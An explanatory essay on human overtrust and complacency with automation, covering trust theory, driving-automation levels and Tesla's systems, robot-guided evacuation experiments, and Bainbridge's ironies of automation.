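# Overtrust in robots and automated driving, and formal models of trust in machines

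## Trust, reliance and levels of driving automation

Overtrust means trusting a machine to do more than it can. Researchers first studied it in people such as pilots and plant operators, who had to decide when to leave work to automatic controls. Anyone whose car can steer itself now faces the same decision, as do people using much simpler tools. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching, and asks a decision tool which way to go. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

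The hiker needed a safe route, but the tool could only find a short one. Trust is the hiker's expectation that the tool will do the task well enough in a situation where failure would have bad consequences. Reliance is the act of taking the left path on the tool's advice. Capability is how well the tool performs the task under the conditions at hand, regardless of what the hiker thinks of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches capability and changes as capability changes. When trust is lower than capability, the person undertrusts the machine. Overreliance is reliance that the machine's capability and the consequences of failure do not justify. The definition includes consequences because a failure rate of one in a hundred is tolerable in a program that suggests songs but not in a brake.

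### Lee and See's account of trust

Researchers still use the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004): the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a person or a machine. Earlier writers had used the word for a belief, an intention or even the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See distinguished these using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme, and reliance is the behaviour it can lead to. For example, a driver who believes that her car has held its lane for a month comes to trust it, intends to let it steer on the way home, and switches on the automated steering when she reaches the motorway.

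Lee and See also named three kinds of information that trust can rest on. Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as that month of lane-keeping. Process is how it works, for instance by finding the painted lines with a camera. Purpose is what its designers built it for, such as driving on motorways with clear markings. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be more fragile than trust that rests on several. If the whole month was dry, a driver who has only that good performance to go on has also learned nothing about how the car handles snow, whereas a driver who knows about the camera and the painted lines can work out that snow will be a problem before meeting any.

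Lee and See describe three properties of well-placed trust, of which calibration is the most familiar. A driver overtrusts a car by expecting it to hold its lane when snow covers the markings, and undertrusts it (which they call distrust) by gripping the wheel on a dry, well-marked motorway where the car almost never drifts.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good machines from bad ones. Suppose someone estimates the success rates of several machines. The true rates run from 50% to 99%, but her estimates rise only from 80% to 85%. She overtrusts the worst machine by 30 percentage points and undertrusts the best by 14. If her estimates rise linearly with the true rates, she is right only about a machine that succeeds about 83% of the time. Telling her to be more or less trusting would only change the success rate at which her estimate is correct.

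Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver may trust the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but doubt that it will stop for a red light. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when heavy rain begins and recovers when the rain stops. A driver whose trust has low specificity applies one general opinion of the car to every situation. That opinion can be accurate on average but badly wrong at a particular junction.

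Benk and Sokol think that the field expects too much of calibration. Calibrating trust requires a standard for judging whether the machine is correct, but the hiker needed to know which path would not end in injury, and nobody could have looked that up. The hiker might also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience, and asking only whether to trust the tool leaves out those options. Specificity answers only part of this objection, by allowing the hiker to trust the tool about distance and nothing else. However, Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and keeping a car in its lane is much closer to one of those than crossing a mountain in a storm is.

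### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Lee and See built on an older vocabulary. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, divided what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching an automatic system on or off.

Misuse means overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

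Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which designers cause when they overlook how rare the hazard is. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every hazard but also sounds in 1% of the safe cases. It will then sound falsely about ten times for each real warning. Operators who start ignoring the alarm are responding sensibly to experience, but they will ignore the real warning too.

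Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An operator left to monitor a machine that rarely fails will often watch it less and less, which is known as complacency.

The four terms describe conduct, so they do not include overtrust and undertrust, which are expectations. In Lee and See's scheme, overtrust leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse. But a person can misuse a machine without overtrusting it, so an investigator who finds misuse still has to determine its cause.

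### Why trust and reliance come apart

Workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation all affect whether people rely on a machine, and Lee and See warn against confusing their effects with those of trust. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Some people rely on automation because they do not recognise that a manual alternative exists, which *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) includes among the causes of misuse. People can also trust a system highly but rely on it only partly. A pilot may be confident in the autopilot and still scan the instruments, because scanning takes little effort and a mistake could kill everyone on board.

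Fatigue, by contrast, can make a driver rely on automation without trusting it. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the car's driver-assistance software engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, though investigators had not independently confirmed that the software was active. If his account is true, he relied on the car completely, but this does not show whether he trusted it. He may have believed that the car could manage alone, or he may have been too tired to stay awake even though he did not believe this.

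Victor Riley, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, tested the causes of reliance in the laboratory. Undergraduates at a computer had to classify characters as letters or numbers while correcting a marker that drifted off its target, and they could hand the classifying to an automatic aid. Riley set the aid's accuracy at 50% or 90%, varied the workload and the uncertainty, and counted how many students used the aid. According to MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the proportion did not fall after the aid had failed. A heavier workload is no evidence that an aid has become more accurate, so the extra reliance probably came from need. This is an inference, because Riley recorded whether students used the aid, not what they thought of it.

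He then ran a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third of whom kept using the automation throughout its failure. This could reflect either overtrust or habit, since pilots work with automation every day. Counting who used the aid cannot distinguish between the two.

### Questionnaires and observed behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what they do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures trust with the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire in which respondents rate nine statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover the system's competence, whether it acts in the user's interest, the risk of using it, and the legal or physical safeguards behind it. The trust score is the average rating. The study surveyed 711 people about facial recognition for police work and 227 about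 biometric payments, and also asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". In the payments survey, some neighbouring phrases did not correspond to reliably different scores, so the study merged the seven into four bands.

They treat the top answer as a sign of possible overtrust. It can only hint at overtrust, which depends on both what a person expects of a system and what the system can do, because the questionnaire measures only the expectation. Complete trust is sometimes nearly accurate, as with a pocket calculator. The respondents were also judging hypothetical systems from a short video. Beltrão and colleagues say it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour.

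Behavioural measures include how often people switch a system on, how often they follow its advice and how many of its failures they catch. They capture the behaviour that matters for safety, but that behaviour depends on fatigue and workload as well as trust. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers often blur the distinction between trust and reliance by using one measure, how often a user follows the machine's recommendations, as evidence of both trust calibration and reliance. Such a study cannot detect a person who relies on a machine without trusting it.

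When researchers take both measures, the results can be surprising. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who gave participants a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation and then had them monitor an automatic system that sometimes failed. With the system's reliability held constant, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the others, although one would expect more trusting people to miss more failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine, but say this needs more investigation. It may also be that a general attitude to machines is a poor guide to how closely someone monitors a particular machine in a single session.

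The same problem arises in road crashes. Vehicle data may show that a driver let the car steer for several minutes, but they don't show what the driver expected the car to do, and after a fatal crash the driver may not be alive to explain.

### The SAE levels

How much of the driving a driver can properly leave to a car depends on the kind of automation it has. SAE International, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards, defines six levels of driving automation.

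| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises at all times and takes over when necessary |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | May stop supervising, but must take over when the car asks |
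| 4 | Drives within a defined area or set of conditions | Need not take over within those limits |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human driver could | Travels as a passenger |

*Self-Driving Levels and Tesla*, an unofficial guide, presents the scale as a measure of a system's maturity. InsideEVs' *What Tesla Autopilot And Full-Self Driving Can And Can't Do* gives Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as an example of Level 3, or conditional automation. Waymo's cars, which carry passengers within mapped areas with no human driver, are at Level 4, as TechSpot notes. Engineers call the roads, speeds and conditions they design a system for its operational design domain, and the limits at Levels 3 and 4 are examples.

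In Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains responsible for noticing hazards, such as a stopped lorry, a faded lane line or a pedestrian, and for acting if the car does not. This responsibility is hard to keep in mind because the software also detects many hazards, and on most trips the car brakes before the driver needs to. Drivers who let the car steer are using the system normally, but they are overrelying on it if they also leave it to notice hazards. An observer can find it impossible to tell the difference until something goes wrong.

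A system's level also reflects who is responsible more than how well the car drives. A manufacturer can improve a Level 2 system for years, and it remains at Level 2 as long as the driver must supervise it.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla sells two systems with very different scopes at that level. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and adjusts it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Tesla says Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), nevertheless found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. This amounts to overtrust,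 although NHTSA did not use that term. By January 2026 Tesla had stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada and left only the cruise control as standard, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Tesla Pivots to Full-Service Driving in US, Canada* (2026).

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is meant to drive the whole journey. In a Model Y owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists its tasks as following the route, changing lanes without asking for confirmation, turning at junctions, negotiating roundabouts, and stopping for traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla recommends Autosteer for multi-lane roads with clear markings but allows FSD on any type of road, including residential streets. On a customer page with the same title, Tesla tells buyers that the car can drive itself "almost anywhere" under their active supervision, and that they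 must not become complacent. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

Drivers who want calibrated trust in Tesla's FSD have to keep track of what it can do as it changes. Tesla began releasing version 15 in November 2026, about a year after version 14. The driver must still watch the road at all times. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), cars with an older computer run a reduced edition of version 14, so two Teslas that show the same feature name on the screen may differ in what they can do.

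Tesla's manual warns that rain, faded lane markings and dirty cameras can affect performance, and that drivers may have to intervene in construction zones, at complex intersections and on narrow roads with oncoming cars. It also tells drivers never to predict when or where the car will stop or continue at intersections. A driver who followed that instruction would have no expectation of what the car would do there, and so would not trust it and would check every intersection as if the car could not see it.

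## Experiments in which people followed faulty robots

A driver whose trust in her car is calibrated will rely on it less at intersections after seeing it misjudge one. Robotics researchers have tested whether people adjust their trust in this way by letting them watch a robot fail and then seeing whether they follow it. The best-known test is a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Robinette, Li, Allen, Howard and Wagner describe in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

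### The staged fire

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a Georgia Tech experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. The researchers hoped to station robots in high-rise buildings to guide people out in an emergency, but they did not tell the volunteers what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and driven by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. Sometimes the robot led the volunteer into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

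In the conference room, with the door closed, the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could follow the robot or go back to the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

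In the main experiment, 26 people faced this choice and all of them followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette said the team had expected those 13 people not to follow. The group is small, but if 79% of people would follow a robot after seeing it perform that badly, all 13 would do so only about one time in 20. A true rate much lower than 79% is therefore hard to reconcile with the result.

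The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory follow-ups that tested different kinds of failure. Some people followed the robot even after it had stopped moving and an experimenter had told them it was broken. The robot pointed six volunteers to a dark room with a couch partly blocking the entrance. Gizmodo reported that two of them squeezed past the couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came to get them, and two left by the emergency exit. Robinette told R&D Magazine that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Of the ten volunteers who were in neither the main experiment nor the dark-room group, nine therefore followed the robot and one left by the marked exit.

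The 2016 paper stresses that most people in the dark-room group, four of the six, did not leave safely the way they had come. But only two did what the robot indicated, and with so few people, the true rate of following its directions could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Georgia Tech adds that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. They seem to have given more weight to an error they could see at that moment than to one from ten minutes before.

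Of the follow-ups, the dark room still bears most directly on overtrust, because the robot's advice in the main experiment was not bad. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the volunteers could see smoke in the hallway they had come in by. Gizmodo suggested that they may have assumed the robot was programmed to choose the best exit, which might not be the entrance if, for instance, the fire was near it. Someone could assume this even about a robot that had just got lost on the way to a meeting, because finding a conference room and knowing the fire exits are different functions. A person whose trust has what Lee and See call functional specificity may doubt a machine's ability at one but not the other.

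### The same choice on a screen

The result surprised the team partly because their own virtual experiments had found a significant loss of trust after a single failure, as reported in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015). *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two such experiments in full. People recruited online had to find their way out of an office-like maze twice, and before each round they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led them to a corner with no exit and stopped. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants did not know it would.

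In one version, participants were told to act as if in a real emergency and had 60 seconds to "survive". About 70% of the 129 participants chose the robot in the first round. Many who turned it down said this was because they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. About half of the robot's users stopped using it after it had failed them once, compared with one in 30 after it had guided them efficiently.

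The other version offered a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. Of the 60 people the robot had guided badly, 42 (70%) chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 (83%) it had guided well, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 20 of those 42 chose the robot without saying they trusted it, and 12 of the 20 said they were curious.

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) describes an online experiment that was more like the staged fire. A robot led participants through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. The screen then told them that a fire alarm had sounded and that they would die unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. After a direct walk to the meeting room, 71%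 followed the robot, but only 24% did after a detour. Across all versions of the experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit, as the team had expected volunteers in the real hallway to do. If the true rate of following the robot in the hallway had also been 24%, the chance of all 13 following it would have been less than one in a million.

A single sentence from the robot could persuade many of these people to follow it again. During the alarm, when it apologised for the detour, promised to be a better guide this time or said that its exit was closer, people followed it about as often as they followed the efficient robot. An apology or promise straight after the detour had no significant effect. The claim about the exit was inaccurate, since both exits were about the same distance away, but participants did not try to check it.

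### Why the physical robot kept its followers

Georgia Tech suggested that the robot may have become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. But people who took part virtually were surely under time pressure too, since they had only 30 or 60 seconds. Unlike the people in the real building, they had no smoke, no ringing alarm and no robot standing in front of them.

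Other experiments with physical robots also found that people comply after errors. Salem and colleagues (2015) had a faulty home robot make odd requests, and participants carried them out despite its mistakes. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people would, under certain conditions, follow a robot's odd and potentially destructive instructions. Robinette and colleagues compared these results with those from their maze, and thought the simulated threat to survival had made their own participants less compliant by focusing them on getting out. They also noted that the other two teams had used real environments. The staged fire combined a threat to survival with a real environment, and everyone in the main experiment followed the robot. This is evidence that the maze participants complied less because of the setting rather than the threat.

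Another possibility is that people in the hallway did not see the detour as a failure. While designing the maze, the team discarded several kinds of failure because participants did not notice them. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Even in the virtual office, 36% of those who had taken the detour said the robot had done a good job. A visitor to an unfamiliar building might well think that a robot entering the wrong room was taking a strange route on purpose. But this cannot explain why people followed a robot that an experimenter had described as broken.

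Results from the virtual experiments also vary considerably. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) reports an experiment in which a mistake had a much smaller effect. Participants met either a single robot that led them all the way to an exit or a chain of robots that each pointed to the next. In some conditions, they also saw a crowd running the other way.

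| What the participant had seen | Followed one robot that led all the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | under 12% | 3% |

With no crowd, a mistake by the robot that led people all the way reduced following by 15 percentage points, compared with 47 in the earlier virtual office. Part of the gap between the virtual and physical results may therefore come from details of each experiment's design, such as how the robot moves and how obvious its mistake is. Wagner says that the group's attempts to confirm simulation results with physical experiments have had "mixed results". A crowd reduced following by 30 points even when the robot had made no mistake. The volunteers at Georgia Tech had nobody else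 to follow, and the result might have been quite different if any of them had seen other people leaving by the marked door.

### Explanations that work without informing

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), tried to get people to follow a robot instead of a crowd. In their simulation, a robot led each participant in a figure-of-eight around office cubicles to a meeting room. When an emergency began, a crowd of animated figures ran to the left, and the robot offered to lead the participant to an equally distant exit on the right.

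When the robot gave no message, 12% of participants followed it. The figure was 22% when the robot asked whether they would like to follow it, and 25% when it added the uninformative reason "because I am a robot". It was 32% when the robot called itself an emergency robot, and 44% when it claimed to know the closest exit, almost as many as followed the crowd.

The team suggests that empty explanations can also make people more likely to follow a robot, an idea they took from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues on how people respond to requests. Their data for this are weak, because the increase from 12% to 25% was not statistically significant and only the last two messages had rates significantly higher than the group that received no message. That group also came from an earlier study, so the comparison depends on the two sets of online participants being alike.

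In the stronger result, the robot's claim to know the closest exit nearly quadrupled the number of people who followed it, even though no exit was closest and the robot had just shown that it was a poor guide. An accurate explanation could help people calibrate their trust, but a false one can be just as persuasive to someone with no time to check it. In a second experiment with 120 people, a long explanation persuaded no more of them than a short one and delayed their escape by about seven seconds.

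When Nayyar's team asked participants what they had done, about 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but in the four groups that received a message, fewer than a third ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started to follow the robot and then changed their minds. Wagner has found that recorded movements often conflict with people's accounts of their own behaviour, so any survey taken after an evacuation calls for caution.

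### Later experiments with physical robots

The same laboratory later staged physical evacuations at Penn State. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports one condition with 14 participants. The researchers paid them $50 each and did not warn them about an emergency. A robot led each person to a cubicle to read an article. Four minutes later, smoke alarms went off and the robot gestured towards an unfamiliar exit, which was further away than the door they had entered through. Both exits had clear signs. Of the 14 participants, 12 followed the robot.

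This supports the finding that people will follow a physical robot past a door they know. It does not test whether they will do so after the robot has failed, because the robot made no staged mistake on the walk to the cubicle. People do not always follow a physical robot. Wagner describes an evacuation experiment by another group in which only about 12% of evacuees did.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) studied failure outside emergencies in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. They had 30 people do simple construction tasks with a four-legged robot, which fetched bricks or counted those left in storage. Trust, measured by repeated questionnaires, rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. After a failure the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance, which restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching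 task and 38% in the counting task. This agrees with the virtual evacuations, in which a mistake also reduced trust. It is also compatible with the staged fire, where the researchers counted how many people followed the robot, because people can lose trust in a robot and still follow it.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025) claims that a robot's attentiveness, and not only its performance, can lead people to trust it, even when it is wrong. Each participant first took turns with a robot examining cubes in an outdoor search, then solved puzzles after seeing the robot's recommended answers. But participants got no feedback on their own answers or the robot's, so those who accepted a wrong answer were not ignoring a known failure.

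### Whether the participants trusted the robot

Wagner has continued to generalize from this work. The abstract of his February 2024 talk, Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), states that people "tend to overtrust robots, relying on them when they should not". The dark room clearly showed such reliance, but only in two people. Overtrust is harder to establish because it concerns what people expected, and the main evidence is where they walked.

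The group treats the decision to follow the robot as a measure of trust, reasoning that a person who follows it takes a risk, but a volunteer who suspected that the smoke was fake risked nothing. Wagner acknowledges that subjects know they are in an experiment, that a sham emergency is hard to make convincing, and that word of it can spread quickly among potential participants at a university. In the bonus version of the maze, where only a dollar was at stake, many people kept using the robot out of curiosity even though they did not trust it. Volunteers who realized that the fire was staged might have followed the robot for the same reason.

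Disbelief in the fire does not fully explain the result, though, because everyone in the virtual office knew there was no fire, and most of them still abandoned the robot after a detour. Something about being in the building must also have mattered, possibly trust in the researchers. A volunteer could reasonably assume that a university would not let a robot lead people into danger, and so follow it whatever they thought of its navigation. One participant in the maze similarly said that they did not trust the robot but did trust its programmers. The two people who stood beside the robot at the dark room until the researchers came for them also behaved as if they expected someone to be in charge.

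Volunteers may also have felt obliged to comply, because the researchers had asked them at the start to follow the robot and had put it in charge of showing them the way. Georgia Tech's "authority figure" explanation is similar, since people can obey an authority without expecting it to be right. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority so that people who would otherwise ignore an alarm will leave. If this works, the number of people who follow a robot will be an even poorer measure of trust.

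Some evidence supports the researchers' view that people who followed the robot trusted it. All six people in the dark-room group said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again, which suggests that they had trusted it before. But they said so after discovering where it had sent them, when it would have been awkward to say anything else. In the second round of the emergency version of the maze, people's reports of trust matched their choices closely, with a correlation of 0.745 (1 is perfect agreement). This supports reading the choice as trust in that setting. In the bonus version the correlation was only 0.422, so the match depends on what people think is at stake, and it is unclear what people in the staged fire thought was at stake.

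An experiment could separate some of these explanations by replacing the robot with a printed arrow that pointed to the same dark room. If people followed the arrow as often as the robot, their behaviour would have little to do with robots. Testing whether people followed the robot because they trusted the university would require a robot they did not associate with the researchers. Researchers cannot wait for a real fire to settle the matter, because emergencies are rare and hard to predict (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023, *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*).

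Even if the volunteers trusted the university more than the robot, the danger in a real building would be much the same. A company that installs a guide robot in an apartment block vouches for it, as the university did, and tenants may assume that someone has tested it. Their trust would then not depend on how well the robot had guided them before, so they might follow it even after seeing it get lost in the lobby.

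## Why people stop monitoring automation that rarely fails

The volunteers in the staged fire at Georgia Tech followed a robot that half of them had just seen go wrong. Most people who rely on automation rarely see it fail. A car that steers itself may hold its lane on every trip for months, but its driver must still watch for a failure.

Drivers often stop watching a car that rarely fails, and they tend to stop gradually. At first a driver watches closely because she does not know what the car will do. Every time she checks, the car is where it should be, so checking has no visible benefit. It also keeps her from reading a message or looking for her sunglasses. She starts doing these things on straight, empty stretches, and when nothing bad happens she does them elsewhere. When the car finally drifts or fails to brake, she is looking at something else and notices late or not at all.

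A driver has become complacent once she monitors an automated car less than its failure rate and the consequences of a failure require. This can happen even if she is not lazy and knows that the car can fail, because she cannot learn from trips without failures how much checking is enough. Until the first failure, a driver who looks up every two seconds and one who looks up every thirty have the same record of safe trips.

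### The 1993 flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

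The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. It stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the others. In the questionnaire experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which also held reliability constant, even the better group missed nearly half of the failures.

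However, people whom Parasuraman and colleagues asked only to monitor the systems detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. People could therefore spot the failures, at least for the length of a session, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. The experimenters assigned that work, whereas a driver whose car is steering itself has little to do and may find her own distractions, such as answering messages.

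The result also suggests that rare failures may not be the only reason people stop watching. The constant-reliability condition included automation that stayed at the low reliability level and so failed relatively often. Consistent behavior may matter as much, because nothing prompts the person to look again.

Complacency does not appear in every experiment. One simulation of air traffic control did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be less alert and worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when a computer helped to find them. Still, the main pattern is so regular that researchers have reproduced it in a computer model. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a network of simple connected units whose behaviour matches several experimental findings, including the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of varying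 reliability. The model also reproduces the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. Something like complacency can therefore arise without an attitude of trust, since the network has none.

### Complacency and automation bias

People can also make mistakes by relying on a machine instead of checking the other available evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem the machine didn't flag. A driver who follows the navigation system onto a closed road makes an error of commission. Failing to notice a car in the next lane because the blind-spot light is off is an error of omission.

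The experiments use different kinds of failure to study complacency and automation bias. The 1993 simulation tested whether anyone noticed a malfunction that the automation did not report. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared missing advice with incorrect advice at the automation's first failure after a run of correct performance. They treated missing advice as a test of complacency and incorrect advice as a trigger for automation bias. The dark room at Georgia Tech was a case of incorrect advice.

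Complacency and automation bias are not sharply distinct, because an error of omission looks much like a complacent lapse. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Someone who misses a failure or follows bad advice may never have looked at the information that would have revealed the problem.

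The review also found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. This suggests that a warning in the owner's manual is unlikely to keep drivers attentive. Hundreds of uneventful trips may influence drivers more than a warning they read once.

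### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the simulation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem lay in the operator's job. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider human operators unreliable try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

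People are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

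Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check them. If the computer works faster and considers more factors than the operator can, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

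The second job, taking over, requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than normal.

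Operators who take over from automation also need to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act without this preparation and with very little information. The best automatic systems make this worse because they give operators the least practice, so Bainbridge concludes that such systems may need the most investment in training.

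Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to cars better than others. Most people who own a car with Level 2 automation still drive by hand for part of most trips, so their basic skills may not fade much. But knowledge of the current situation matters even more on a road than in a plant, because a driver may have only a few seconds to act. Bainbridge thought designers needed a reliable automatic response for failures that fast. If they could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Level 2 automation instead leaves the driver as the last safeguard, even against hazards that develop within seconds.

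Monitoring a car also differs from watching a quiet display because the view through the windscreen constantly changes, which may keep a driver alert for longer than half an hour. However, most of those changes require nothing from her if the car is steering well, and she can watch a busy road and still not notice that the car has started to drift.

### More automation and worse takeovers

If Bainbridge was right, adding automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for instance, automation at these stages could point out abnormal symptoms, diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment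 or give the drug. A system counted as more automated if it took on a later stage or did more within a stage.

The analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
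|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

More automation helped in routine operation and made the work feel lighter, but people tended to know less about what was happening and did worse when they had to take over. The evidence on takeovers came from nine experiments, five of which showed this harm. The method counted only whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations do not show how much worse people performed.

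The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only supplied or interpreted information with automation that also chose the action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeovers. A Level 2 car chooses when to steer and brake, so it is the kind of automation that most impairs takeovers. But only two of the six experiments measured takeovers, so the −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Some researchers who study complex workplaces also doubt that laboratory results like these can predict what happens there.

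### Drivers who used partial automation for a month

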